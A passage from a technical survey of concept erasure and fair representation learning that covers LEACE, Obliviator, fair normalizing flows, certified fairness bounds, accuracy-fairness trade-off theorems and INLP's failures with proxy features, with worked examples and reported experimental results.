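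Equal averages over everyone don't imply equal averages among people with the same outcome Y. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on chest X-rays in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Y was whether the patient had a collapsed lung, and A was whether the image showed a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. In one test they computed LEACE from the same representations they released, so its guarantee held exactly. A logistic regression that also received the diagnosis still detected tubes with AUCs of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. Their variant equalises the averages within each diagnosis, a linear form of class-conditional invariance, and lowered the AUCs to 0.502 and 0.483.

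### Nonlinear attackers

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear attacker without damaging the rest of Z is intractable unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated. They suspect that erasing an attribute is at least as hard as extracting it, and Z could contain A in encrypted form. Later methods don't refute this. They are designed to give the groups the same distribution of Z, which would defeat every attacker, and researchers then use probes to test how close they came.

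Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keep the edit linear but choose it with a nonlinear criterion. Their density-matching method, LEOPARD, projects Z onto r dimensions and trains the projection to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups. A second term keeps the result close to an orthogonal projection, so distances within the remaining dimensions don't change. The method had trouble removing strong linear differences, so a better version applies a form of LEACE first. The table gives results for the biographies, where always guessing the larger gender group is 53.5% accurate. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that train a neural network to spread out the representations within each group.

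| Representation | Gender, nonlinear probe | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEACE, then density matching, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then density matching, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |

At 50 dimensions the probe is within a point of chance, but profession accuracy has fallen by 26 points. On tweets with race labels inferred from dialect, a probe still scored 57.2% (chance was 50%) with only 15 dimensions left. With FaRM and KRaM, the probe scored 53.7%. Saillenfest and Lemberger explain that a linear projection has to delete many dimensions when the representation encodes the attribute nonlinearly.

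Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, make the edit itself nonlinear. Their method, Obliviator, reshapes the representation over many rounds. Let Z₀ be the original representation, Zᵢ the input to round i and Z′ the output of that round's encoder. Each round has two steps:

1. Train the encoder to minimise HSIC(Z′,A) − τ₁·HSIC(Z′,Y) − τ₂·HSIC(Z′,Z₀) − τ₃·HSIC(Z′,Zᵢ). HSIC is the kernel measure of dependence, so the first term removes A and the others preserve useful information. The weights τ set their relative importance.
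2. Realign the output. Among functions of Z′ that have no covariance with A in the kernel's feature space, find those that correlate most strongly with Y, Z₀ and Zᵢ. This is an eigenvalue problem, so it needs no further training. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

The encoder's objective uses HSIC, which adds up many ways two variables can depend on each other, so an encoder can lower its loss by sacrificing a weak but useful dependence. The second step, realignment, corrects this weakness by making task information easier to detect before the next encoder is trained. If the developer has no labels for Y, the terms for Z₀ and Zᵢ have to preserve the task information indirectly.

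Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on the biographies and on tweets with race labels, where the task was to predict either sentiment or mentions of other users. They measured leakage by the accuracy of the best of several nonlinear probes. On versions of BERT fine-tuned for each task, the best earlier method left probe accuracy 12 percentage points above chance for mentions, 13 for sentiment and 14 for biographies. Obliviator reduced it to approximately chance on all three. With the original BERT and no task labels, the best earlier method left it 12 points above chance for mentions, 9 for sentiment and 8 for biographies.

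Obliviator preserved more task information on some language models than on others. On the biographies, GPT-2 gave about the same trade-off as BERT, while small LLaMA and DeepSeek models, several years newer than BERT, gave better ones. When Obliviator used profession labels with DeepSeek, complete erasure reduced profession accuracy only mildly. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off partly reflects how a model represents people, not only an unavoidable link between gender and profession. This is plausible, but the comparison covers one dataset, and the trade-off worsened in a separate test when they skewed the training sample.

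Obliviator minimises an estimate of HSIC from a sample, so it doesn't guarantee a bound on how much information about the protected attribute remains. Akbari and colleagues also kept erasing until the probes performed close to chance, so the probes' failure partly reflects this stopping rule.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler design, a conditional autoencoder. An encoder turns the original representation Z₀ into Z, and a decoder reconstructs Z₀ from Z and A together, as in Gitiaux and Rangwala's compression method. The loss is the reconstruction error plus λ · HSIC(Z,A). The theorem behind the design has four assumptions:

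- A and some remaining content U together determine Z₀, and no two combinations of them give the same Z₀.
- U is independent of A.
- The decoder reconstructs Z₀ perfectly.
- Z is independent of A in the population.

Under these assumptions, Z keeps all of U, and no other deterministic representation that is independent of A keeps more information about Z₀. The main step is short. Since Z₀ determines A,

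I(Z₀;Z) = I(A;Z) + I(Z₀;Z|A) = 0 + H(Z₀|A) = H(U).

Independence makes the first term zero. Perfect reconstruction makes the second equal to H(Z₀|A), because Z and A together leave no uncertainty about Z₀.

The theorem therefore assumes that the attribute has been removed and proves that nothing else was lost. Simai and colleagues state that the theorem describes representations that meet these conditions, but does not prove that training will find one. The second assumption is also unrealistic for the biographies, since men and women are unevenly spread across professions. In a simulation, small violations of this assumption caused only small losses.

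The experimental results are stronger than the theorem alone would suggest. On BERT's representations of the biographies, with gender accuracy at about 56%, the autoencoder kept about 74% profession accuracy without using profession labels. Obliviator kept about 61% with those labels and 56% without them. On LLaMA, the autoencoder kept about 81%, against 66–74% for Obliviator, but gender accuracy was about 63%, so the representations still clearly leaked gender.

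### Bounds that cover every attacker

A developer who can't make Z exactly independent of A may still be able to bound the consequences. The largest gap in acceptance rates that any yes-or-no decision based on Z can produce is the total variation distance between the groups,

TV = ½ Σ |P(z|A=0) − P(z|A=1)|, summed over the values of Z,

with an integral in place of the sum if Z is continuous. This is also the best possible score for Madras and colleagues' adversary. If TV is 0.05, nobody can produce a gap of more than 5 percentage points from Z alone, whatever classifier they use.

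Fair normalizing flows, which Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev introduced in 2022, make it possible to compute the distance between the groups' distributions of the representation Z. A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network with an exact formula for how it changes a probability density. The developer estimates the distribution of the input X in each group, then trains a separate flow for each group so that the two distributions of Z match. Each flow is one-to-one, but a man and a woman pass through different flows and can receive the same Z, so information about the protected attribute A can disappear.

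The developer can sample from the estimated distributions to bound the total variation distance (TV) between two groups at any chosen confidence level. However, this bound applies only to the estimated distributions. To bound TV in the real population, the developer has to add the total variation error of each group's estimate. If the bound is 0.05 and each estimate is off by 0.10, the true TV could be as large as 0.25. These errors are very hard to measure for high-dimensional data such as images.

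FARE avoids density estimates by allowing Z only a finite number of values, so the developer can count how often each value occurs in each group. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes FARE's certificates as upper bounds on the gap for any later classifier, which hold with high probability on new data. The guarantee applies to the population the sample came from.

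The guarantee is much looser when Z can take many values. Suppose a developer counts 5,000 new people from each group and wants 95% confidence. A standard bound on the error of such counts adds 6 percentage points to the measured distance if Z has 8 values, and 27 points if it has 256. FARE calculates its certificates differently, but Luo and colleagues found them loose too, often several times larger than the gap they wanted to allow. A developer also can't choose the limit in advance, and can only adjust settings until the certificate is low enough.

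Luo and colleagues designed their own method, FRG, so that the developer chooses both the largest acceptable gap ε and the acceptable probability of failure δ. It works as follows:

1. Reserve part of the data for a final test. Use the rest to train an encoder that is likely to pass it.
2. Train an adversary to predict A from the encoder's representations, again without the reserved data.
3. Run the adversary on the reserved data and compute a confidence interval for the gap between the groups' rates of positive guesses.
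4. Release the encoder if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The developer can't keep trying new encoders on the same reserved data, because one would eventually pass by luck. The test is also hard to pass when ε is small. With 1,000 people from each group, δ = 0.1 and an adversary that guesses "yes" for half of them, the interval extends about 3.7 percentage points either side of the measured gap, so passing at ε = 0.04 would require a measured gap below about 0.3 points.

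FRG bounds the gap for every later classifier by ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over repeated draws of the training data. If many developers ran FRG with δ = 0.1 on separate samples from the same population, at most 10% of them should receive an encoder that exceeds the limit. The guarantee does not mean that a particular released encoder has a 90% chance of being fair.

In experiments on two census datasets and one health dataset, Luo and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and trained each method on 20 random training sets. FRG stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time and returned an encoder at least 90% of the time. Most of the six earlier methods exceeded the limit more often, especially when the later task was to predict A. Twenty runs are few for checking a probability, since even 20 successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 14%.

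The guarantee assumes that people in the data are independent draws from one population and that the sample is large enough for a standard t-test. It also assumes that the adversary is the best possible, since a better one could produce a larger gap than the one tested. Luo and colleagues approximate the best adversary by training one. FARE doesn't need this assumption because its representation takes a finite set of values, so a developer can work out the best attack by counting.

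### A theorem about a population and a measurement on a sample

Ravfogel and colleagues define guardedness separately for a probability distribution and for a dataset, and leave precise bounds for the dataset version to future work. The difference is large in practice. In one study, He and colleagues applied LEACE to representations of celebrity photographs from four image models, using 85 pairs of a task and an attribute. On the photographs used to compute LEACE, a logistic regression for the attribute had an AUC of exactly 0.5 every time, as the theorem guarantees. On photographs of other people, AUC averaged 0.538 to 0.554 for linear classifiers and 0.863 to 0.903 for neural networks, depending on the image model.

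Sampling error can explain the linear leakage. LEACE removes the difference between the groups' averages in the sample, which differs slightly from the true difference, so a little remains. He and colleagues show that the squared size of what remains, in standardised units, grows with d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of people or images sampled. With two equal groups it is about 4d/n. Their representations had 768 dimensions, and they fitted LEACE to roughly 93,000 photographs at a time, so the remaining difference would be about 0.18 standard deviations. The best linear classifier would then have an AUC of about 0.55, close to what they measured. With 10,000 photographs, the same calculation gives an AUC of 0.65.

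More data would shrink that error but would not stop neural networks from recovering the attribute, because LEACE's theorem does not cover them. An AUC of 0.5 on the fitting data is therefore no evidence that the attribute is gone from the population. To check that, a developer needs to test for leakage on people whose data was not used to fit the edit.

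## How much accuracy is lost when attribute and outcome are correlated?

If the protected attribute A helps to predict the outcome Y, a representation Z that contains no information about A must lose some information about Y. Two short proofs give a minimum for this loss, one in errors and one in bits. Both minimums are for accuracy against the recorded outcomes in the population the training data came from. Removing information about A can make a model more accurate on a different population.

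### A minimum number of errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under demographic parity the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their outcome rates. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of each group with a positive outcome, and let r be the share with a positive prediction, which parity makes equal in both groups. False positives push r above a group's outcome rate and false negatives push it below, so a group's error rate is at least the distance between the two. Therefore

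Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − r| + |r − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

Suppose 50% of the men and 20% of the women who apply for a job would succeed in it. If an employer must accept the same share of each group, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 30%, even if the employer knows exactly who would succeed. The employer can accept 20% of each group and wrongly reject 30% of the men, accept 50% of each and wrongly accept 30% of the women, or accept 35% of each and make errors on 15% of each. At least one group's error rate must be at least half the difference between the groups' success rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) warns that this minimum error could be large in criminal justice. In the COMPAS data, as McNamara and colleagues prepared it, 58.7% of African-American defendants and 43.9% of the others reoffended, so at least one group's error rate would be 7.4% or more.

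Overall accuracy can hide these errors. If men make up 90% of the applicants, accepting 50% of each group gives an overall error rate of only 3%, although the error rate among women is 30%. A training objective that counts every applicant equally favours this solution.

Removing only part of the information about the attribute lowers the minimum sum of the groups' error rates. If the groups' acceptance rates differ by g, the same argument gives a minimum of |p₀ − p₁| − g. The total variation distance between the groups' representations can replace g, since g can't exceed it. With outcome rates of 50% and 20% and a distance of 0.05, the error rates sum to at least 0.25.

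### What removal costs in practice

The bound compares a fair predictor with a perfect one, but real models already make errors. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on Adult with an adversary that predicted sex from its last hidden layer:

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 |
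| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 |

In this dataset 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women have high incomes, so exact parity requires the error rates for men and women to sum to at least 0.197. The ordinary network's error rates already summed to well over that, so the bound doesn't imply that they had to increase. A weight of 5 reduced the parity gap by 83% and accuracy by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight to 50 reduced accuracy by another 3.5 points and barely changed the gap. Zhao and Gordon describe the results as consistent with their theory, but the summed error in every row is so far above the bound that the experiment hardly tests it.

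The early reductions are cheap because they can come from close calls. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, show that the best classifier under such a penalty uses a threshold that varies from person to person. In the form that McNamara and colleagues use, with equal costs for both kinds of error, it accepts someone with features x when

P(Y=1|x) − ½ > λ · (P(A=1|x) − ½),

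where A = 1 marks the group with more positive predictions. Rejecting someone with a 55% chance of success adds 0.10 expected errors, while rejecting someone with a 95% chance adds 0.90. A small λ changes only decisions of the first kind.

The total loss of accuracy depends on how closely the two probabilities in this formula are aligned, as Menon and Williamson also show. If the features that predict success carry little information about group membership, the developer can remove A and keep most of the accuracy. McNamara and colleagues found that raising the penalty weight increased prediction error only slightly on Adult and COMPAS, and especially little on Adult, even though they trained the encoder without outcome labels. They suggest that features unrelated to the protected attribute can account for much of the predictive accuracy.

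### A maximum amount of information

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, proved a bound in bits. For any representation,

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A).

To see why, note that Z carries at least as much information about Y and A together as about Y alone:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y,A) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y|A).

The last term can't exceed H(Y|A), the uncertainty about Y that remains once A is known. Li and colleagues use H(Y|A) to measure bias strength, where a lower value means a stronger bias.

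Suppose the two groups are equally large and Y matches A 95% of the time. Y then has 1 bit of entropy, but H(Y|A) = h(0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits, so a representation with no information about A can contain at most 0.29 bits of information about Y. If Y always matches A, the representation can contain no information about Y, and no classifier that uses it can beat guessing.

This bound covers any number of groups and outcomes and any amount of leakage, but it can be loose. A representation with 0.29 bits about Y could allow an accuracy of about 80%. The error-sum bound is much stricter here. With outcome rates of 95% and 5%, the error rates sum to at least 0.90, so accuracy can't exceed 55%. The best possible representation would carry only 0.10 bits about Y. It would identify 5% of each group as certain positives and another 5% as certain negatives, and reveal nothing about anyone else.

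### Where existing methods stop working

Li and colleagues also tested how well bias removal methods work as the bias gets stronger. They began with Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit task that Ragonesi and colleagues used. Each digit has its own colour in training, while the test images have random colours. The training colours vary slightly, and the smaller this variance, the more reliably colour predicts the digit.

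Earlier researchers reported results only for variances between 0.02 and 0.05. Li and colleagues extended the range down to zero and trained every model 15 times at each variance. They looked for each method's breaking point, the largest variance at which a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the method beats an ordinary classifier.

| Method | How it limits reliance on colour | Breaking point |
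|---|---|---|
| EnD | Pushes apart the representations of images with the same colour | 0.012 |
| LNL | Penalises mutual information, estimated with an auxiliary network | 0.009 |
| BackMI | MINE penalty of Ragonesi and colleagues | 0.007 |
| CSAD | Cross-sample penalty of Zhu and colleagues | 0.002 |

All four methods clearly beat the ordinary classifier at the variances that earlier researchers used. LNL and EnD look similar at those variances but fail at different levels of bias, so comparing methods at moderate bias doesn't reliably show which will work under stronger bias. The exact figures depend on the number of runs, since more runs could reveal a smaller benefit.

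For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the target was blond hair and the attribute was sex. For Adult, the target was high income, and the original training set was balanced so that income and sex were unrelated. Li and colleagues strengthened the bias in steps by reducing the share of people who broke the pattern. At the extreme, the CelebA training data contained only blond women and men who weren't blond, and in Adult, sex likewise matched income perfectly. The test sets had equal numbers of all four combinations. As the bias grew, every method's advantage over an ordinary classifier shrank until it disappeared.

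The next table shows the extreme case, where the attribute fully determines the outcome (H(Y|A) = 0). The six methods were LNL, EnD, CSAD and three that discourage reliance on the attribute without estimating mutual information. The information estimates come from MINE and appear to be in nats.

| | CelebA, ordinary classifier | CelebA, six methods | Adult, ordinary classifier | Adult, six methods |
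|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the balanced test set | 66.1% | 63.2–66.8% | 50.6% | 50.1–50.8% |
| Accuracy on people who break the pattern | 33.9% | 29.1–33.9% | 1.2% | 0.4–1.4% |
| Estimated I(Z;A) | 0.57 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

No method reduced the estimated information about sex by more than about 3.5% on CelebA. None reduced it at all on Adult, where it stayed at 0.69 nats (1 bit), the maximum for a binary attribute.

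An encoder can always remove A by discarding Y with it, so the bound that Li and colleagues use to explain these failures does not prevent removal. The six methods kept both A and Y. Li and colleagues think this is probably because the methods give more weight to prediction than to removal. Their experiment used the settings from the original papers, so it doesn't show what a much larger penalty weight would have done.

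A high I(Z;A) also doesn't prove that a model relied on sex. In the extreme CelebA training set, blond hair and sex coincide, so even a perfect hair-colour detector's output would contain all the available information about sex. The low accuracy on people who don't fit this pattern is stronger evidence that the model relied on sex.

### Why the penalty can hit the wrong feature

The coloured digits have the same problem if every 3 in the training data is red and every 7 is green. A representation of shape alone then reveals the colour with certainty, so the penalty is as large for encoding shape, which the developer wants to keep, as for encoding colour.

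If there are some exceptions, the penalty can help. Suppose the two digits are equally common, colour matches the digit in 95% of the images, and shape identifies the digit perfectly. For three possible encoders, the training objective in bits is:

| What Z contains | Prediction loss | I(Z;A) | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| Colour only | 0.29 | 1 | 1.29 | 2.29 |
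| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The shape encoder is the best of the three at λ = 1, but encoding nothing is better at λ = 2. The penalties for shape and colour differ by 0.29 bits, which equals H(Y|A) in this symmetric example. If colour matched the digit 99% of the time, the difference would be only 0.08 bits. This is a plausible reason for the breaking points, because when colour is easier to learn than shape, the penalty pushes the network less strongly towards shape as the correlation rises.

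Penalising I(Z;A|Y) instead would solve the problem when some digits don't have their usual colour, since shape gives no further information about colour once the digit is known. When colour and digit coincide completely, the training data contain nothing that separates the two features, and this penalty doesn't help either, since it is zero for every encoder.

On test images with random colours, colour no longer predicts the digit, so H(Y|A) equals H(Y) and the information bound allows perfect accuracy. The shape encoder achieves this and reveals nothing about colour. The bound limits accuracy on images like those used for training, but a model can be less accurate on those and more accurate on randomly coloured ones.

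*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) makes the same distinction using a causal model of dataset bias. It calls a method effective if it removes information about A that ordinary training would have encoded, and harmless if it keeps the information relevant to the task. It proves that no fair representation can be both when the test and training data come from the same distribution. A developer who expects the penalty to improve accuracy is therefore assuming that the test and training distributions differ.

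### Data from outside the training set

If the training data can't separate the attribute A from the target Y, the developer needs other data that can. *SABAF* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023) states that removing an extreme bias without losing the target requires a second distribution over the same variables in which H(Y|A) is above zero. The paper argues that collecting attribute labels for such data is more practical than collecting target labels, because there are few protected attributes but many possible tasks.

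Their method trains a filter that turns each image into a version with a neutral value of A. It needs no target labels:

1. An encoder computes Z from the image, while a MINE penalty reduces I(Z;A).
2. A decoder receives Z with the true attribute and reconstructs the original image. It also receives Z with a neutral attribute, such as one fixed colour for all digits, and produces the filtered image.
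3. A separate network checks that each output shows the attribute the decoder received. Another compares the filtered images with real ones, so that they stay realistic.
4. After training, the developer freezes the filter, applies it to the biased dataset and trains an ordinary classifier on the result.

Without outside data, the filter did no better than an ordinary classifier on the extreme CelebA set, with 66.3% accuracy on the balanced test. When Li and colleagues added face photographs from another collection, accuracy rose to 71.5%. Accuracy on people who break the pattern rose from 32.2% to 47.2%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. On Adult, outside data raised the balanced accuracy from 50.1% to 74.9%, but that test was very favourable because the outside data were the original balanced training set with its income labels removed.

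The outside data explain much of the gain. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on the extreme dataset, used it to guess the missing target labels in the outside data, and gave the labelled data to all the methods. On CelebA, the best earlier method then reached 70.6% and the filter 72.1%. The improvement on Adult is harder to explain. The classifier that supplied the labels correctly classified only 1% of the test records that broke the pattern, so it should have mislabelled nearly all such records in the outside data. Yet adding the data it labelled raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 50.6% to 60.9%.

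The filter also leaves a lot of information about the protected attribute. After Li and colleagues trained it on the original CelebA data, a new classifier predicted sex from the filtered images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before filtering. Dropping the requirement to reconstruct the image lowered that accuracy to 70.9%, but it also lowered average accuracy on 23 other facial attributes from 81.6% to 43.8%. SABAF is therefore better evidence that outside data can reduce reliance on A than that a filter can remove A.

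### The trade-off under equalized odds

A correlation between the attribute A and the outcome Y doesn't by itself force a loss of accuracy under equalized odds, because a perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds. In *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, Xu (2026) works out when a loss is unavoidable. Xu measures the utility of a prediction Ŷ as I(Ŷ;Y) and its violation of equalized odds as I(Ŷ;A|Y). The frontier is the highest utility any predictor can reach at each level of violation.

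Xu proves that this frontier is concave if the developer may choose at random between predictors and records the choice. The proof works because a recorded random choice averages both utility and violation. If one predictor has 0.30 bits of utility and a violation of 0.02, and another has 0.20 bits and no violation, tossing a fair coin between them gives 0.25 bits and a violation of 0.01. Along a concave frontier, each further reduction of the same size in the violation loses at least as much utility as the one before. However, choosing at random means that two identical applicants may get different decisions.

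The second result applies when X, the features other than A, give no information about A once Y is known, and every combination of group and outcome occurs. In that case, no predictor that satisfies equalized odds, even one that uses A as an input, can have more utility than the best predictor based on X alone.

For example, suppose 60% of the men and 40% of the women would succeed in a job, the groups are equally large, and the only feature besides sex is a test that is right 55% of the time for everyone. Following the test gives 55% accuracy and satisfies equalized odds. Sex predicts success better than the test does, so accepting every man and no woman gives 60% accuracy, but it violates equalized odds as badly as possible. Any rule more accurate than the test must violate equalized odds to some degree.

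The first assumption is strong. On Adult, a model without sex as an input had almost no measured violation, which Xu takes as consistent with the assumption. But predictions can carry little information about sex even when the features carry a great deal. Ceccon and colleagues found that Adult's other columns reveal sex. Xu used far fewer features than most researchers, which may explain some of the difference.

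Xu traced the trade-off between utility and equalized odds on real data by penalising an estimate of I(Ŷ;A|Y), computed by averaging the predicted probabilities within each combination of outcome and group. On bank marketing records, most of the violation could be removed with little loss of utility, but utility fell steeply as the violation approached zero. On Adult and COMPAS, utility fell gradually. The utility lost in the last step towards equalized odds therefore has to be measured for each dataset. This also requires enough people in every combination. In a task with 20 occupations and nine racial groups, Xu had 2,576 people for 180 combinations, an average of about 14 each.

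### When accuracy need not fall

When A and Y are unrelated in the population, the outcome rates are equal, H(Y|A) equals H(Y), and both bounds allow perfect accuracy. When they are related, a developer who wants equalized odds can still avoid a loss if the features identify Y almost perfectly. Under demographic parity, an imperfect model may also lose nothing if the penalty happens to correct its errors. Accuracy may improve on a population where A and Y are less correlated than in the training data. Li and colleagues trained models on the original CelebA data and tested them on balanced sets for the 23 facial attributes. An ordinary classifier averaged 78.1% accuracy, and the six earlier removal methods averaged between 78.4% and 81.1%.

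The recorded outcomes may be biased. Suppose half the men and half the women would succeed in a job, but past managers recorded success for only 20% of the women because they underrated the other 30% who would succeed. A model that correctly identifies everyone who would succeed gives positive predictions to 50% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. Measured against the records, its error rate is 0% for men and 30% for women, because its correct predictions about the underrated women count as errors. These rates sum to 0.30, the minimum the bound allows.

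McNamara and colleagues note that when past decisions were biased, fairness measures that don't depend on those decisions, such as demographic parity, may be more suitable. Equalized odds doesn't correct for that bias, because a model that perfectly copies the managers' records satisfies it. Demographic parity sets how many women the model accepts, but the model still learns which women to accept from the same records. A developer can't tell from X, A and the recorded Y alone whether a gap of 30 points comes from biased managers or from a real difference. Distinguishing the two requires outcomes the managers didn't influence, such as later performance on a task with an objective score.

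## What gets removed when other features are proxies?

A penalty on the mutual information between the representation Z and the protected attribute A depends on a classifier or estimator network, which uses any feature that helps it predict A. These features can include ones the task needs, like shape in the coloured digits, and the encoder may discard them along with the features that encode A itself. The penalty can also miss proxies, for example when nobody recorded the attribute they stand for.

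### How the removal direction goes wrong

Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers for each job applicant. The sign of z_A gives the applicant's sex, and the sign of z_Y shows whether the applicant would succeed. In this sample, 80% of applicants fit the pattern "men succeed, women don't":

| Applicants | Share | z_A | z_Y | z_Y after one removal step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would succeed | 40% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
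| Men who would not | 10% | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Women who would succeed | 10% | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| Women who would not | 40% | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Adding z_Y doesn't make a classifier more accurate, since z_A alone identifies everyone's sex, but it can widen the margin, the distance between the classifier's boundary and the nearest applicant. With z_A alone, the margin is 1. With equal weights on z_A and z_Y, every applicant is 1.41 from the boundary, the widest margin possible here. A classifier that maximises its margin therefore uses suitability to predict sex.

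Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes the classifier's direction from Z, which here replaces z_Y with (z_Y − z_A)/2. A head that used only z_Y, and so ignored sex, now gives scores that depend on sex. Four in five applicants score zero, and no head can be more than 60% accurate. A second round removes everything left in Z. Deleting only z_A would have kept accuracy at 100%.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this mixing occurs even under conditions that should favour the classifier:

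- The encoder is frozen, and separate coordinates of Z, centred on zero, encode A and the task.
- A linear boundary on the coordinates for A separates the two groups perfectly.
- Among the people closest to that boundary, the task coordinates also separate the groups.

A linear classifier that maximises its margin then always gives some weight to the task coordinates. Logistic regression approaches the same classifier if it trains for long enough on separable data. Only the people nearest the decision boundary determine the margin, so a correlation among a few of them is enough to give the task coordinates weight. INLP's first projection therefore damages the task coordinates, and later projections can't repair them. Each projection in a new direction also removes a dimension from Z, and after many rounds this can destroy everything in it.

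In the adversarial version of the proof, the encoder outputs a single number, which a linear head and a linear adversary both use. The desired encoder outputs only task information. Kumar and colleagues construct another encoder that adds a little information about A. If the people nearest the head's boundary fit the pattern, this moves them further from the boundary and widens the head's margin. Each person's number has the same sign under both encoders, so the adversary's accuracy doesn't change. Under further conditions on the people nearest the two boundaries, the combined objective also favours the encoder that uses A, and training moves away from the desired one. The proof doesn't cover a nonlinear adversary, which could use the size of the number as well as its sign.

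### Two meanings of a clean representation

Kumar and colleagues consider removal successful if Z keeps the task features and loses the features that would change if someone changed A in the input. By that standard, z_Y contains nothing that needs removing, although it predicts sex with 80% accuracy. Marginal invariance is a stricter standard, and for a developer who wants it, the bound on the groups' error rates limits task accuracy in this sample to 70%. INLP lowers accuracy to 60% after one round and 50% after two, and the loss below 70% comes from the method rather than the developer's goal.

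A developer who wants class-conditional invariance can avoid the problem in this example by training the classifier only on applicants with the same outcome. z_Y is constant among them, so the classifier has to use z_A. Kumar and colleagues build a clean probe for comparison in the same way, by training it on examples with the same task label. This method requires trustworthy outcome labels and enough people from both groups with each outcome.

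### Tests on real and synthetic text

The proofs assume frozen, neatly separated representations, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without those assumptions. They varied the share of examples in which the task label matched the attribute, starting at 50%, where the two are uncorrelated. For the three real datasets, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on samples of 10,000 texts.

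To test INLP, they first trained a model on examples that all had the same value of the attribute, such as only tweets by women, so the model had no reason to use it. They then froze the model and applied INLP, which ideally would have changed nothing.

| Dataset | Task | Attribute to remove | Accuracy after many rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Does it contain a number word? | Sentence length | 50% at every correlation |
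| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words | 50%, except with no correlation |
| PAN16 tweets | Does it mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60%, except with no correlation |
| Tweets with race labels | Is the sentiment positive? | Author's race | Below 60%, except with no correlation |

Stronger correlations destroyed the task information sooner. Retraining the head after every projection helped, but on the three datasets where it was tried, accuracy still fell by more than 20% when over 80% of labels matched. The synthetic result needs more caution because accuracy fell to 50% even without a correlation, so proxies can't be the whole explanation. A developer would also normally stop projecting once a probe performed at chance.

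Stopping INLP early can leave the model more dependent on the attribute that INLP was supposed to remove. On the synthetic text with 80% of labels matching, Kumar and colleagues looked at the model when its accuracy first dropped. At that point, changing only the sentence length changed its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP began.

For adversarial training they used gradient reversal with values of λ up to 2, and measured the result with a spuriousness score. Let the minority be the examples that break the pattern between task and attribute. The score for a model f is

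ψ(f) = |1 − (f's accuracy on the minority) / (a clean model's accuracy on the minority)|.

If a clean model is right on 80% of these examples and f on 60%, the score is 0.25. The clean model is trained on examples that all have the same value of the attribute. On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the score but left it well above zero at every correlation. On both sets of tweets, it made no significant difference. On the synthetic text, adversarial training produced a nonzero score even though ordinary training had a score of zero.

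They also started adversarial training from clean models, and the spuriousness score rose. The adversary may not have caused this, because the task loss on correlated data also rewards reliance on the attribute. Ordinary training on the same data might have had a similar effect.

Probes couldn't reveal these failures. After adversarial training on MultiNLI, a probe's accuracy stopped falling at roughly the share of examples whose task and attribute labels match. A representation with only task information would produce the same accuracy, because the task label predicts the attribute that often. The spuriousness score avoids this ambiguity by testing what the model uses instead of what Z contains. On the synthetic text, it correlated at 0.83 and 0.95 with the direct test of changing sentence length, though the reported p-values imply only about six data points for each correlation. However,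 a model that has lost task information also gets a high score, whether or not it relies on the attribute.

Kumar and colleagues recommend first applying any removal method to a clean model to check that it doesn't make the model worse. Later researchers have tried to limit the damage. According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), earlier attempts to keep more task information lost the guarantee against linear classifiers, and the paper aims to provide both. Avitan (2026), in *MANCE*, restricts each edit to the region where representations of natural inputs lie, on the theory that this disturbs correlated concepts less. The problem is still not solved in general, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that in controlled settings existing methods either revealed a lot about the attribute or lost all other information.

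### A skewed sample creates its own proxies

The correlation may exist only in the data a developer uses for removal. Akbari and colleagues tested this with Obliviator by changing the racial balance within each sentiment class of the tweets with race labels. In the 80% version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. As the skew increased, removing race reduced the accuracy of sentiment predictions more.

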